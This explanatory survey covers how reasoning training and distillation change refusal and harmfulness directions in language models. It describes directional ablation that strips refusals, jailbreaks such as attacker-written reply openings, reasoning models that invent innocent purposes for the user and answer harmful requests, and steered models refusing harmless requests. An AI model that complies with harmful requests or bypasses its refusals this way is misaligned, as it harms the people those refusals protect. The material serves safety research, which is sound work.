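# How reasoning reinforcement learning and distillation change refusal representations in language models

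## Refusal directions, harmfulness features and how reasoning models are trained

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse requests that would help someone do harm, which produces an instruction-tuned model. More recently, developers have added a stage that teaches the model to write out a long stretch of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

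Reasoning training uses mostly maths problems and programming exercises, often with no content about harm, yet models refuse much less after it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested a range of openly available reasoning models, and the models they were trained from, on 313 plainly harmful requests. The starting models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60 to 95%. The pattern held for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including s1.1, which was trained on only about a thousand science questions and puzzles. When asked directly whether each request was safe or unsafe, the reasoning models still answered "unsafe" 95 to 99% of the time.

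The models can still label harmful requests correctly, but they mostly answer them anyway. The internal signal that used to produce refusals might have shrunk or moved elsewhere in the network's internal representations. It might also be unchanged, with the rest of the network no longer acting on it. These faults would need different repairs but produce the same outward behavior, so telling them apart requires examining the model's activations.

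### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. For every token the model keeps a running list of numbers, typically a few thousand of them, called the residual stream. Each layer reads that list and adds something to it. It does so in two steps: an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP step (a small network that works on one token at a time). For the token at position i, entering layer l, the arithmetic is

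x_mid = x + Attention(x at positions 1 to i)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the list into a probability for every possible next token. The values in the list at a given layer and token are called activations, and one can treat them as a point, or an arrow, in a space with a few thousand dimensions.

Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a much later layer can use what an early layer wrote. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) relies on this and separates the vector a step adds from the state it adds to. Its method can then test whether harm is readable from one step's contribution, and separately measure how much that contribution raises or lowers the evidence for refusal in the stream. This can show whether a model recognises a harmful request in one place and writes the refusal in another.

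Models often represent a concept as a direction in this space. If a direction represents "this text is in French", then activations on French text extend further along it than activations on English text. Nobody has shown that every concept works this way, but the idea holds well enough to be useful for quite a few.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, went looking for refusal with about the plainest tool available, a subtraction of two averages. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded the residual stream at the fixed tokens that come after the user's instruction and hand over to the assistant. At a given layer and token, the refusal direction is

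r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The difference-in-means method takes the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts. Any two prompts differ in topic, length and wording, but averaging cancels most of those differences and leaves the ones that systematically separate the two sets. The direction of the resulting vector is the line along which the two averages differ, and its length is the distance between them.

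A subtraction like this finds a direction that correlates with refusal but can't show that refusal depends on it, so the team ran two causal tests. The first, directional ablation, removes the component of the activations along r while the model is running. Across 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refusals of 100 harmful requests largely disappeared and the models gave unsafe answers. Their scores on general knowledge and maths tests mostly stayed close to the originals, so ablation hadn't simply broken them. The second test added r while the models read harmless requests, which they then began to refuse. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

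Much of the later work on refusal starts from this 2024 result, but none of the 13 models was a reasoning model. Arditi and colleagues described their paper as an existence proof and said their extraction method relied on several heuristics. They also warned that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might actually represent something like harm or danger.

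Later work has also complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests for things the model can't do. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another (1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular), and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet pushing the model along any of them had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction for safety refusals left 30 to 50% of refusals in place in the categories unrelated to safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) builds on earlier findings that refusal occupies a small cone of several directions, and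 that two perpendicular directions can still interact when someone intervenes on one of them. A single vector is still workable for intervening on refusals of harmful requests, but it probably summarizes a representation with several components.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

The direction r might stand for harm because Arditi and colleagues built it by subtracting activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones. A well-behaved chat model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so the subtraction doesn't separate harm from refusal. Separating them requires harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

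Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied two kinds of mistake: harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They built one cluster of activations from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster each mistake was nearest to. They did this at both the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing tokens.

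When a model answered a harmful request, the request's activations at the end of the instruction were still close to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, they were close to those of harmless requests, because activations there grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. In a forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the team adds that it also checked neighbouring tokens, and that activations grouped requests by harm in every model only at the last token of the instruction. The team also found that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent.

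There's an innocent explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt, which the summary acknowledges. Perhaps the activations there encode harm as well, and the model has simply misjudged the requests it mishandles. Clusters alone can't rule this out, so the team needed a causal test, and an obvious one fails. Pushing a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse it. (A model that takes a request to be harmful will refuse it, so that is no surprise.)

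Zhao and colleagues used a task they called reply inversion to separate a model's judgment of harm from its tendency to refuse. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. The reply that sounds like a refusal therefore meant that the request was harmless. When asked about a request for help baking a cake, the model correctly replied "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction flipped the reply to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No". So only the harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the request.

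The refusal half of that result is weaker than the harmfulness half, because "No" was already the right answer for the cake and a push towards refusal-sounding words would also produce "No". A reader raised a similar point under the forum post, and Zhao replied that the plotted "refusal rate" in this task is the rate of "No" answers. Zhao also described "refusal direction" as a mainly functional name for a vector that elicits whichever words express refusal in context. Zhao left open whether models have any representation of declining to help beyond a tendency to produce such words.

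The evidence still supports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, and in *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separable directions in five model families. But the separation can depend on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B the two directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and diverge only in the late layers, from about 20 to 28, so activations read at layer 12 will show one signal and those read at layer 27 will show two. Chua and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) weaken the harm signal while the model is reading the prompt. For these jailbreaks, some harm signal reappeared once the model was writing the harmful answer, when it was too late to change the response.

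Zhao and colleagues' most relevant result for reasoning models is that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had "minimal impact" on the models' internal judgement of harm. The harm signal was stable enough to use as a safety filter that kept working after the fine-tuning. If training aimed at removing refusal leaves the recognition of harm in place, it would be a little surprising if training on maths problems destroyed it.

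That inference is tentative. Zhao and colleagues measure the judgement of harm by which cluster an activation falls into, and an activation can move much closer to the boundary without crossing it. Their fine-tuning also targeted the output directly, whereas reasoning training changes how the model reaches an output, often over hundreds of thousands of long examples.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a reason to expect refusal to be more fragile than recognition of harm. The paper tracks when directions form in OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage of training. A refusal-like direction computed in the base model, before any safety training, had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the refusal direction in the finished model. This is above the paper's stricter baseline of 0.070 for unrelated directions, but still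 low. The part of the activation space that carries moral content had settled almost completely before instruction training began, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to its final pretraining form. This suggests that refusal forms later than the representation of moral content, which makes it more plausible that further training could disturb refusal and leave recognition intact. However, the evidence comes from one model, and moral content isn't quite the same as the harmfulness direction.

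### Two ways to train a reasoning model

Developers make reasoning models mainly by distillation or reinforcement learning, and most disputes about refusal involve the difference between the two. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes distillation as showing a model how to reach an answer and reinforcement learning as checking only the answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks a model's final answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name. Earlier reinforcement learning for chat models used a second neural network, trained on human preferences, to score each answer. RLVR replaces that network with a program that gives the model a fixed reward α if it finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

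The Chinese developer DeepSeek set out a full version of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step the training system draws 32 questions and has the model write 16 answers to each, with thousands of tokens of reasoning allowed. A program then checks the results. For maths it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs the submission against test cases. (A further reward goes to answers that put their reasoning between the proper markers.) Next, the system scores each answer against the other answers to the same question:

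advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and we ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the token choices in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right.

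Two parts of the training objective discourage large changes to the model. The first caps how much credit a single update can gain from shifting an answer's probability. The second penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. But the latest model replaces that copy every 400 steps, and DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps, so the penalty slows the drift without putting a real limit on its total size. Over the run, the model's score on a hard school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

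This reward does not target refusal, so any change in refusal under pure RLVR is a side effect. The questions cover maths, code and logic, with no harmful requests, and the checker ignores the content of the reasoning. The model also learns only from text it wrote itself, so training can strengthen or suppress its existing habits but does not teach it to imitate text from other sources.

However, models trained by reinforcement learning can differ greatly in their safety training. The run above produced R1-Zero and started from a base model, which had no refusal training to lose. DeepSeek's released model, R1, went through further stages, including one in which its answers were scored by a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with safety labels. It helps to know which kind of training a model had when interpreting a report that it is safe or unsafe after reinforcement learning.

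The other route, showing the path, is reasoning distillation. A strong teacher model writes out solutions, reasoning included. The developers throw away the wrong or unreadable ones, and a smaller student model trains to reproduce the rest. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. At each position in a trace the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training minimises

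loss = − sum over all tokens of log(probability the student gave to the teacher's actual token)

The loss is computed on every token of the trace, so the student learns the teacher's opening phrases, tone and way of thinking about the user as well as how it does algebra.

DeepSeek published the composition of one large set of such data, the roughly 800,000 supervised examples on which it trained R1 itself partway through development. An intermediate version of the model wrote the reasoning examples, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The general examples drew largely on the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote the reasoning for some of them:

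| Domain | Examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

Maths and code make up about three quarters of the examples and about 92% of the tokens, which are what the loss counts. There is no category for safety. The general examples include creative writing and open questions, for which DeepSeek asked for a thinking process that begins with who the user is and what they really need, including unstated needs. This is sensible for a vague request but might go wrong on a harmful one, since Yong and Bach describe reasoning models that invent an innocent purpose for the user. They found no such phrases in the training data of s1.1, though, so models can evidently learn to invent these purposes without seeing examples.

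*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that DeepSeek's distilled models had no reinforcement learning and no documented safety training of their own. The teacher's safety training affected them only to the extent that it showed in the text the teacher wrote. One of the two distilled models in the study also started from a specialised maths model, which complicates any before-and-after comparison. Among other developers' models, Qwen3-8B learned to reason by distillation from a much larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B combined reinforcement learning with explicit training in reasoning about safety rules.

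Yong and Bach's collection includes models trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, by reinforcement learning alone and by both. Harmful answers increase in all three groups, although the size of the increase may well differ between them.

Both training methods also change where to look for refusal. A chat model without a chain of thought has to settle on refusal or compliance by the time it writes its first word, which is why Arditi and colleagues read activations at the end of the prompt. A reasoning model can do so a thousand tokens later. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore extracted refusal directions both from the tokens at the end of the prompt and from the chain of thought. Measuring only at the end of the prompt could miss a shift toward compliance partway through the reasoning.

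### Comparing a model before and after

Here, "parent" means the checkpoint where reasoning training started, and "successor" means the resulting model. Researchers compare the two with five main measures. A made-up model whose residual stream holds two numbers instead of thousands makes it easiest to see what each one detects.

Suppose the average harmless prompt is at (0, 0) in every version of this model. The refusal direction is then the position of the average harmful prompt, which is (4, 0) in the parent. Suppose also that the parent's later layers produce a refusal whenever the first coordinate is above 2. The parent refuses harmful prompts because their first coordinate is 4.

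Now imagine three successors, all of which answer harmful requests:

- The weakened successor has a refusal direction of (1, 0). The signal points the same way but is too short to reach the threshold.
- The moved successor has (0, 4). The signal is as strong as ever, but it lies along the other axis, where the parent's threshold on the first number can't detect it.
- The disconnected successor has (4, 0), exactly like the parent. Its later layers no longer respond to the signal.

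The length of the direction, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 4 in the parent, 1 in the weakened successor and 4 in the other two. In a real model, training can grow or shrink the whole residual stream, so a raw length means little unless divided by the typical size of the activations.

Cosine similarity ignores length and compares where two vectors point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

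where a · b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Measured against the parent, the weakened successor scores 1, the moved one 0 and the disconnected one 1. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly always almost perpendicular, so even a small cosine can mean something. Reblitz-Richardson puts the chance level for OLMo-3 at 0.012. But the token just before the answer uses only about 15 effective dimensions in that model, and there unrelated directions reach cosines of around 0.4. A cosine of 0.3 might be solid evidence of a relationship at one token and noise at another.

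Projection measures how far an activation extends along a fixed direction, usually one computed in the parent. For a successor, it is the dot product of the successor's activation and the parent's direction scaled to length 1. The average harmful prompt projects to 4 in the parent, 1 in the weakened successor, 0 in the moved one and 4 in the disconnected one. Yong and Bach computed a compliance direction (roughly, refusal with the sign reversed) in the Qwen parent of s1.1 and projected both models' activations onto it. On harmful requests, the parent's projections were strongly negative and s1.1's were strongly positive.

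A fall in projection can mean that the refusal direction has weakened or that it has rotated, and projection alone can't distinguish the two. A successor whose harmful prompts average (1, 3.9) has the same projection of 1 as the weakened successor, but its direction is about as long as the parent's and has mostly rotated away. Yong and Bach partly addressed this by finding that directions taken from the parent could still steer the successor's behaviour.

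Probe accuracy is the share of prompts that a simple classifier sorts correctly from the activations. Suppose prompts scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the parent, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are 4 apart, and a probe is right practically every time. In the weakened successor, they are only 1 apart and the model has stopped refusing, but a newly trained probe still gets about 99.4%. A probe trained on the parent and applied unchanged has its threshold at 2, so it classifies every harmful prompt in the weakened and the moved successor as harmless, and its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. High probe accuracy therefore means little unless we know whether the researchers retrained the probe.

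Reblitz-Richardson's probe for moral content was 100% accurate at all 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3, before and after instruction training, even though supervised fine-tuning rotated the underlying directions by about 40 degrees. The later preference and reinforcement learning stages hardly rotated them further.

The remaining measure is causal effect, meaning whether changing activations along a direction changes refusal. Adding the parent's vector to the weakened successor moves harmful prompts from 1 to 5, past the threshold, and restores refusal. In the moved successor, the parent's vector has no effect, but the successor's own vector induces refusal if the later layers have learned to use the new axis. If they haven't, the signal has been disconnected as well as moved. In the disconnected successor, neither vector induces refusal.

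| | Length | Cosine with parent | Projection on parent's direction | New probe | Adding parent's vector | Adding its own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 4 | ~100% | refuses | refuses |
| Weakened (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99.4% | refuses | refuses if scaled up |
| Moved (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | ~100% | no change | refuses |
| Disconnected (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 4 | ~100% | no change | no change |

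*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports this pair of tests on real models, though after safety training rather than reasoning training. The experimenters steered each finished model with the refusal vector from its supervised checkpoint, then with a vector re-estimated from the finished model. Across four model families, the original vector still worked after every training method except one, which amplified the refusal vector during training. After that method, both vectors steered less well. If the signal had only moved, the re-estimated vector would have worked, so in the terms of the toy example this looks more like a partial disconnection.

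Real successors won't fit neatly into three categories. *RefusalGuard*, which studied ordinary fine-tuning, reports that the refusal geometry drifts and distorts together. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that the choice of training method alone changes how a model computes refusal, even among methods that all aim to teach refusal. A successor could also have an unchanged harmfulness direction and a smaller refusal direction, so a researcher would need to measure both.

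## How much refusal falls, measured against the parent model

The simplest way to measure a loss of refusal is to send harmful requests to a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model and count the harmful answers. Two studies from 2026 did this with a wide range of models, and both found losses. But neither study compared every reasoning model with its actual parent, and the choice of comparison model affects the size of the loss and sometimes whether there is one.

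### Refusal with and without reasoning training

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reasoning models with five instruction-tuned ones, all between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. It tested refusal with HADES, a set of adversarial prompts about violence, financial fraud, privacy violations, animal abuse and self-harm. The safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that do not get a harmful answer, or 100% minus the attack success rate. The instruction-tuned models scored 80%, while DeepSeek's distilled models, the R1 distills, scored 20%.

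Kini and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a model that wrote something alarming in its chain of thought and then refused still got credit for refusing. The fall in refusal is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of scoring. They also define a utility score for helpfulness on harmless requests but report no results for it. A model can earn a high safety score by refusing nearly everything, and the utility score would have shown whether the instruction-tuned models did that.

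The distills were less compliant than the instruction-tuned models on some tests. In a privacy test whose prompt held people's personal data and three examples of an assistant giving such data away, the instruction-tuned models leaked the next person's data 97% of the time and the distills 50%. Distills also declined to answer 32% of simple questions about right and wrong, against 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models. Some of these may not be real refusals. The smallest s1.1 model was counted as refusing every short ethics question when it saw no worked examples and none when it saw five, so it was probably failing to give its verdict in the required words.

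Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, using 32 open models from thirteen families and five sets of harmful requests. AdvBench, XSTest and HarmBench each contain a few hundred plain requests. SorryBench and StrongReject contain about 9,000 and 11,600, many of them wrapped in known jailbreaks. The researchers had a safety classifier judge each response nine times and used the majority verdict. They concluded that distilling reasoning data into a model systematically degrades its safety, both when the model writes a chain of thought first (slow thinking) and when it answers straight away (fast thinking).

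Their scoring rule is stricter than the one Kini and colleagues used. A response counts as safe only if the chain of thought and the final answer are both safe. For four models that can run in either mode, Li and colleagues published the parts separately. The figures below are attack success rates on SorryBench, without any attack beyond the jailbreaks already in the set:

| Model | Fast thinking | Slow thinking, final answer only | Slow thinking, thought or answer |
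|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Under the strict rule, slow thinking raises the average attack success rate by 7 percentage points. If only the final answer counts, the increase is 1.5 points. Most of the average increase therefore comes from responses where the classifier flagged the chain of thought but not the final answer, and Li and colleagues say their classifier is slightly too quick to flag chains of thought that merely discuss a harmful request. The effect varies by model. Qwen3-32B gives nearly twice as many harmful final answers when it thinks first, while GLM-4.5-Air gives fewer.

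These comparisons are also between two modes of one model. Both modes use the same reasoning-trained weights, so the comparisons can show what writing a chain of thought does when the model answers, but not what reasoning training did to the weights.

### Models that refuse better when they reason

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are the clearest exception. Li and colleagues ranked all 32 models by their worst result across several attacks, and the three safest were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which can reason before answering. Without an attack, GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly safe on AdvBench, XSTest and HarmBench even in fast mode, so reasoning could barely improve its results.

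The benefit of slow thinking appeared under an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, so that the model continues from text that already agrees to help. On AdvBench, GPT-OSS-120B gave no harmful answers under this attack in slow mode, but the attack succeeded 35.2% of the time in fast mode. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to self-reflection, and their example transcripts support this. In them, a GPT-OSS model continues from the planted opening, starts checking the request against its safety policy and then refuses. Across all 32 models, slow thinking lowered the average success rate of the strongest version of this attack by 5.8 percentage points.

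Reasoning made the two GPT-OSS models, GLM-4.5-Air and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B more resistant to the jailbreaks in SorryBench and StrongReject, but it made Huawei's openPangu model and several Qwen3 models less resistant. A chain of thought seems to protect models like GPT-OSS that learned to use it to check requests against safety rules, but it may do little for models that learned to use it only for maths.

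A few developers now publish both an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model built from the same base. Li and colleagues tested three such pairs. The two Qwen reasoning models were less safe than their instruction-tuned counterparts under ordinary conditions, but safer when someone had written the opening of the reply for them. The reasoning version of Mistral's Ministral-3-14B was less safe than its counterpart in every condition, which was not true of any other family in the study.

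The newest models in either study are the Ministral pair, from December 2025. DeepSeek released the R1 distills in January 2025, except for one in May. Neither study includes open-weight models released in 2026, whose developers may well have paid more attention to safety during reasoning training, since the later Qwen and Mistral models score better in the ranking.

### The parents of the R1 distills

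*DeepSeek-R1* lists the checkpoint from which each of the six original distills started. DeepSeek trained all of them in the same way, with two or three passes over the roughly 800,000 supervised examples. The table sets the true parents beside the models that the two 2026 studies used for comparison:

| R1 distill | Parent | Had the parent had safety training? | Comparison in Kini and colleagues | Comparison in Li and colleagues |
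|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No (maths base model) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | not tested |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No (maths base model) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | No (base model) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | No (base model) | not tested | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | No (base model) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | not tested |
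| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes | not tested | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |

The third column is based on the models' names, since developers mark instruction-tuned versions with "Instruct". Only the largest distill came from a model that had learned to refuse. Kini and colleagues tested four distills, all from parents that hadn't learned to refuse, and compared them with four instruction-tuned relatives. The fall from 80% to 20% is therefore a real difference between models that people can download, but it doesn't measure how much distillation reduced refusal.

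The distills probably didn't learn much refusal from their training data. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek added safety rewards in the last stage of R1's training, after it had put together the 800,000 examples. The distills therefore seem to have learned from the reasoning of an earlier R1 checkpoint that had not yet been through safety training, though some of the general examples may have contained refusals.

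The gap between an instruction-tuned model and a distill has two parts:

refusal(instruct) − refusal(distill) = [refusal(instruct) − refusal(parent)] + [refusal(parent) − refusal(distill)]

The first bracket is the effect of safety training that the distill never had, and the second is the effect of reasoning training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful AdvBench requests to each of the two models needed for the first bracket, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The instruct model refused 98% of the requests and the base model refused 21%, so the first bracket is 77 percentage points.

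If the distilled model refused 40% of the same requests (an invented figure), its refusal rate would be 58 points below the instruction-tuned model's but 19 points above its parent's. Counting opening phrases is a crude way to measure refusal, and a base model that doesn't refuse may ramble or write another question instead of giving a useful harmful answer. Even so, the parent refuses only a fifth of harmful requests, so there is little refusal for distillation to remove.

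Toxicity scores show how much the choice of comparison matters. Kini and colleagues asked models to continue offensive text under system prompts that encouraged toxicity, and scored the results from 0 to 100 with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater:

| Distill | Instruction-tuned comparison | Distill's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 27.5 | 36.4 | +8.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 57.4 | 46.4 | −11.1 |
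| Qwen-14B | 57.7 | 47.7 | −10.0 |
| Llama-8B | 8.1 | 50.1 | +42.0 |

The four distills score between 36 and 50, while the comparison models range from 8 to 58. Distillation appears to make Llama's score much worse and two of the Qwen models' scores slightly better, mostly because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored much better than the Qwen models to begin with.

The same problem affects models trained by reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR-1.5B scores 36.2 on this test. Kini and colleagues compare this with 27.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and count the difference as damage from reinforcement learning. But DeepScaleR's developers started from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distill, which scores 36.4, so reinforcement learning changed the score by only 0.2 points.

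Li and colleagues mostly compared the distills with their true parents, and the losses of refusal they found are much less uniform. Under an attack that adds text to the end of the user's request, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distill resisted better than its parent, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones were about as vulnerable as theirs. The Llama-70B distill, the only one with a safety-trained parent, got much worse. Its attack success rate on AdvBench was 58.6%, against 7.9% for the comparison model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. That model is one version older than the true parent, but a version change seems unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points. DeepSeek had given this distill the lowest starting learning rate of the six, so its weights received the smallest initial updates.

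A distill isn't always less safe than an instruction-tuned relative. Li and colleagues compare the May 2025 distill with the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which is instruction-tuned. Under a stronger version of the same attack, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 16.1% of SorryBench requests and the distill to 9.0%. When the attacker wrote the opening of the reply, the rates were almost equal, at 36.5% for Qwen3-8B and 37.3% for the distill. The overall verdict of "systematic degradation" therefore depends heavily on that second kind of attack.

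### What a base model holds before safety training

A parent model that never learned to refuse may still have something like a refusal direction in its activations. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each chat model and measured how closely the matching base model's activations lined up with it. Activations on harmful prompts lined up more closely than those on harmless prompts, although the base models had had no safety training. This suggests that safety training uses a distinction already present in the base model.

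Du and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They computed a refusal direction separately in the base model, in a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and in the finished instruction-tuned model, each time by the difference-in-means method. The base model's direction had a "very low" cosine similarity with the other two. They then tested whether each direction could change refusals in the finished Llama model:

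| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction has almost no effect on the finished model, but a refusal direction from an instruction-tuned model also controls refusal in its base model. Du and colleagues credit the second finding to an earlier post by Kissane and colleagues, *Base LLMs Refuse Too*.

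These findings are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Arditi and colleagues tested whether harmful and harmless prompts separate along the chat model's direction. Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's own direction, the difference between its averages for harmful and harmless prompts, points the same way. In the two-number model from the previous section, the first answer can be yes while the second is no.

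As before, the average harmless prompt sits at (0, 0). In the instruction-tuned model, the average harmful prompt sits at (4, 0), and the model refuses when the first number is above 2. Now let the average harmful prompt in the base model sit at (1, 6). The second number stands for everything else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, such as topic and tone. The cosine similarity between the two directions is

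(4 × 1 + 0 × 6) / (4 × √37) ≈ 0.16

which is low, and close to the 0.155 that Reblitz-Richardson measured between the base and finished versions of OLMo-3. Yet the harmful and harmless prompts in the base model still lie 1 apart on the first number. As with the weakened successor in the earlier example, that is enough to sort nearly all of them correctly along the instruction-tuned model's direction. Arditi and colleagues saw this kind of separation.

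The steering results follow too. Adding the base model's vector, (1, 6), to a harmless prompt in the instruction-tuned model raises the first number only to 1, so the model still answers. Removing the base model's direction from a harmful prompt lowers the first number only from 4 to about 3.9, so the model still refuses. Adding the instruction-tuned model's vector, (4, 0), to a harmless prompt in the base model raises the first number to 4. That is enough for a refusal if the base model's later layers respond to that number as the instruction-tuned model's do, and the findings of Kissane and colleagues suggest that they do.

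Adding the base model's own refusal direction to the base model raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, so the direction does induce some refusal. Adding the same direction to the intermediate model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, raised them from 1% to 85%. Du and colleagues describe the transfer from base to later models as limited, which is right for the finished model but understates the transfer to the intermediate one. They also choose the layer and token where each direction works best, and if that choice differs between models, the difference alone will lower the cosine similarity between their directions.

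Du and colleagues found quite different results for a truthfulness direction, which they computed by the same method from true and false statements. Its cosine similarity was high across the base, intermediate and finished models. A probe built from the base model's direction classified statements from the finished model's activations about as well as the finished model's own probe, within 4 percentage points on all six test sets. Steering with either model's direction had nearly the same effect.

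One explanation is that predicting text well requires a base model to distinguish true statements from false ones, but rarely requires it to refuse anything, which it learns mainly through later training. The prompts may also explain part of the contrast. The truthfulness prompts included four worked examples, so the base model and the finished model were doing the same task. The refusal prompts were instructions without examples, which a finished model treats as requests and a base model may treat as text to continue.

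Comparing a distill of a base model with the instruct version of that base model can make it look as if reasoning training weakened and rotated the refusal direction, even if it did neither. Suppose distillation left the internal geometry of Llama-3.1-8B unchanged. The distill's refusal direction would still have a low cosine similarity to that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the distill would show a smaller projection and refuse much less often, because it never had the strong signal that safety training builds. Yong and Bach avoided this problem by comparing s1.1 with the Qwen model it was trained from, which did refuse harmful requests.

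## The view that reasoning training erodes the safety structure

Perhaps the simplest explanation for lost refusal is that reasoning training damages the parts of the model that produce refusals. A model may use some of the same neurons and directions to solve maths problems and to refuse harmful requests. If so, training that changes them to improve maths will make the model worse at refusing, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In the terms of the toy example, the successor would be weakened, moved or both. The damage should also appear however the model learned to reason, and Kini and colleagues did report losses across supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation.

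Most of the evidence for this view comes from experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model themselves and compared it before and after. This design avoids a problem with the R1 distills, most of whose parent models had never learned to refuse.

### Training on maths problems

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, call the effect reasoning-induced misalignment. They fine-tuned four models of standard design and four mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. All eight were open models. The training data came from three sets of maths problems: MATH401 contains arithmetic with no working, MATH500 contains problems with worked solutions, and GSM8k contains over 7,400 school word problems, most of which take several steps.

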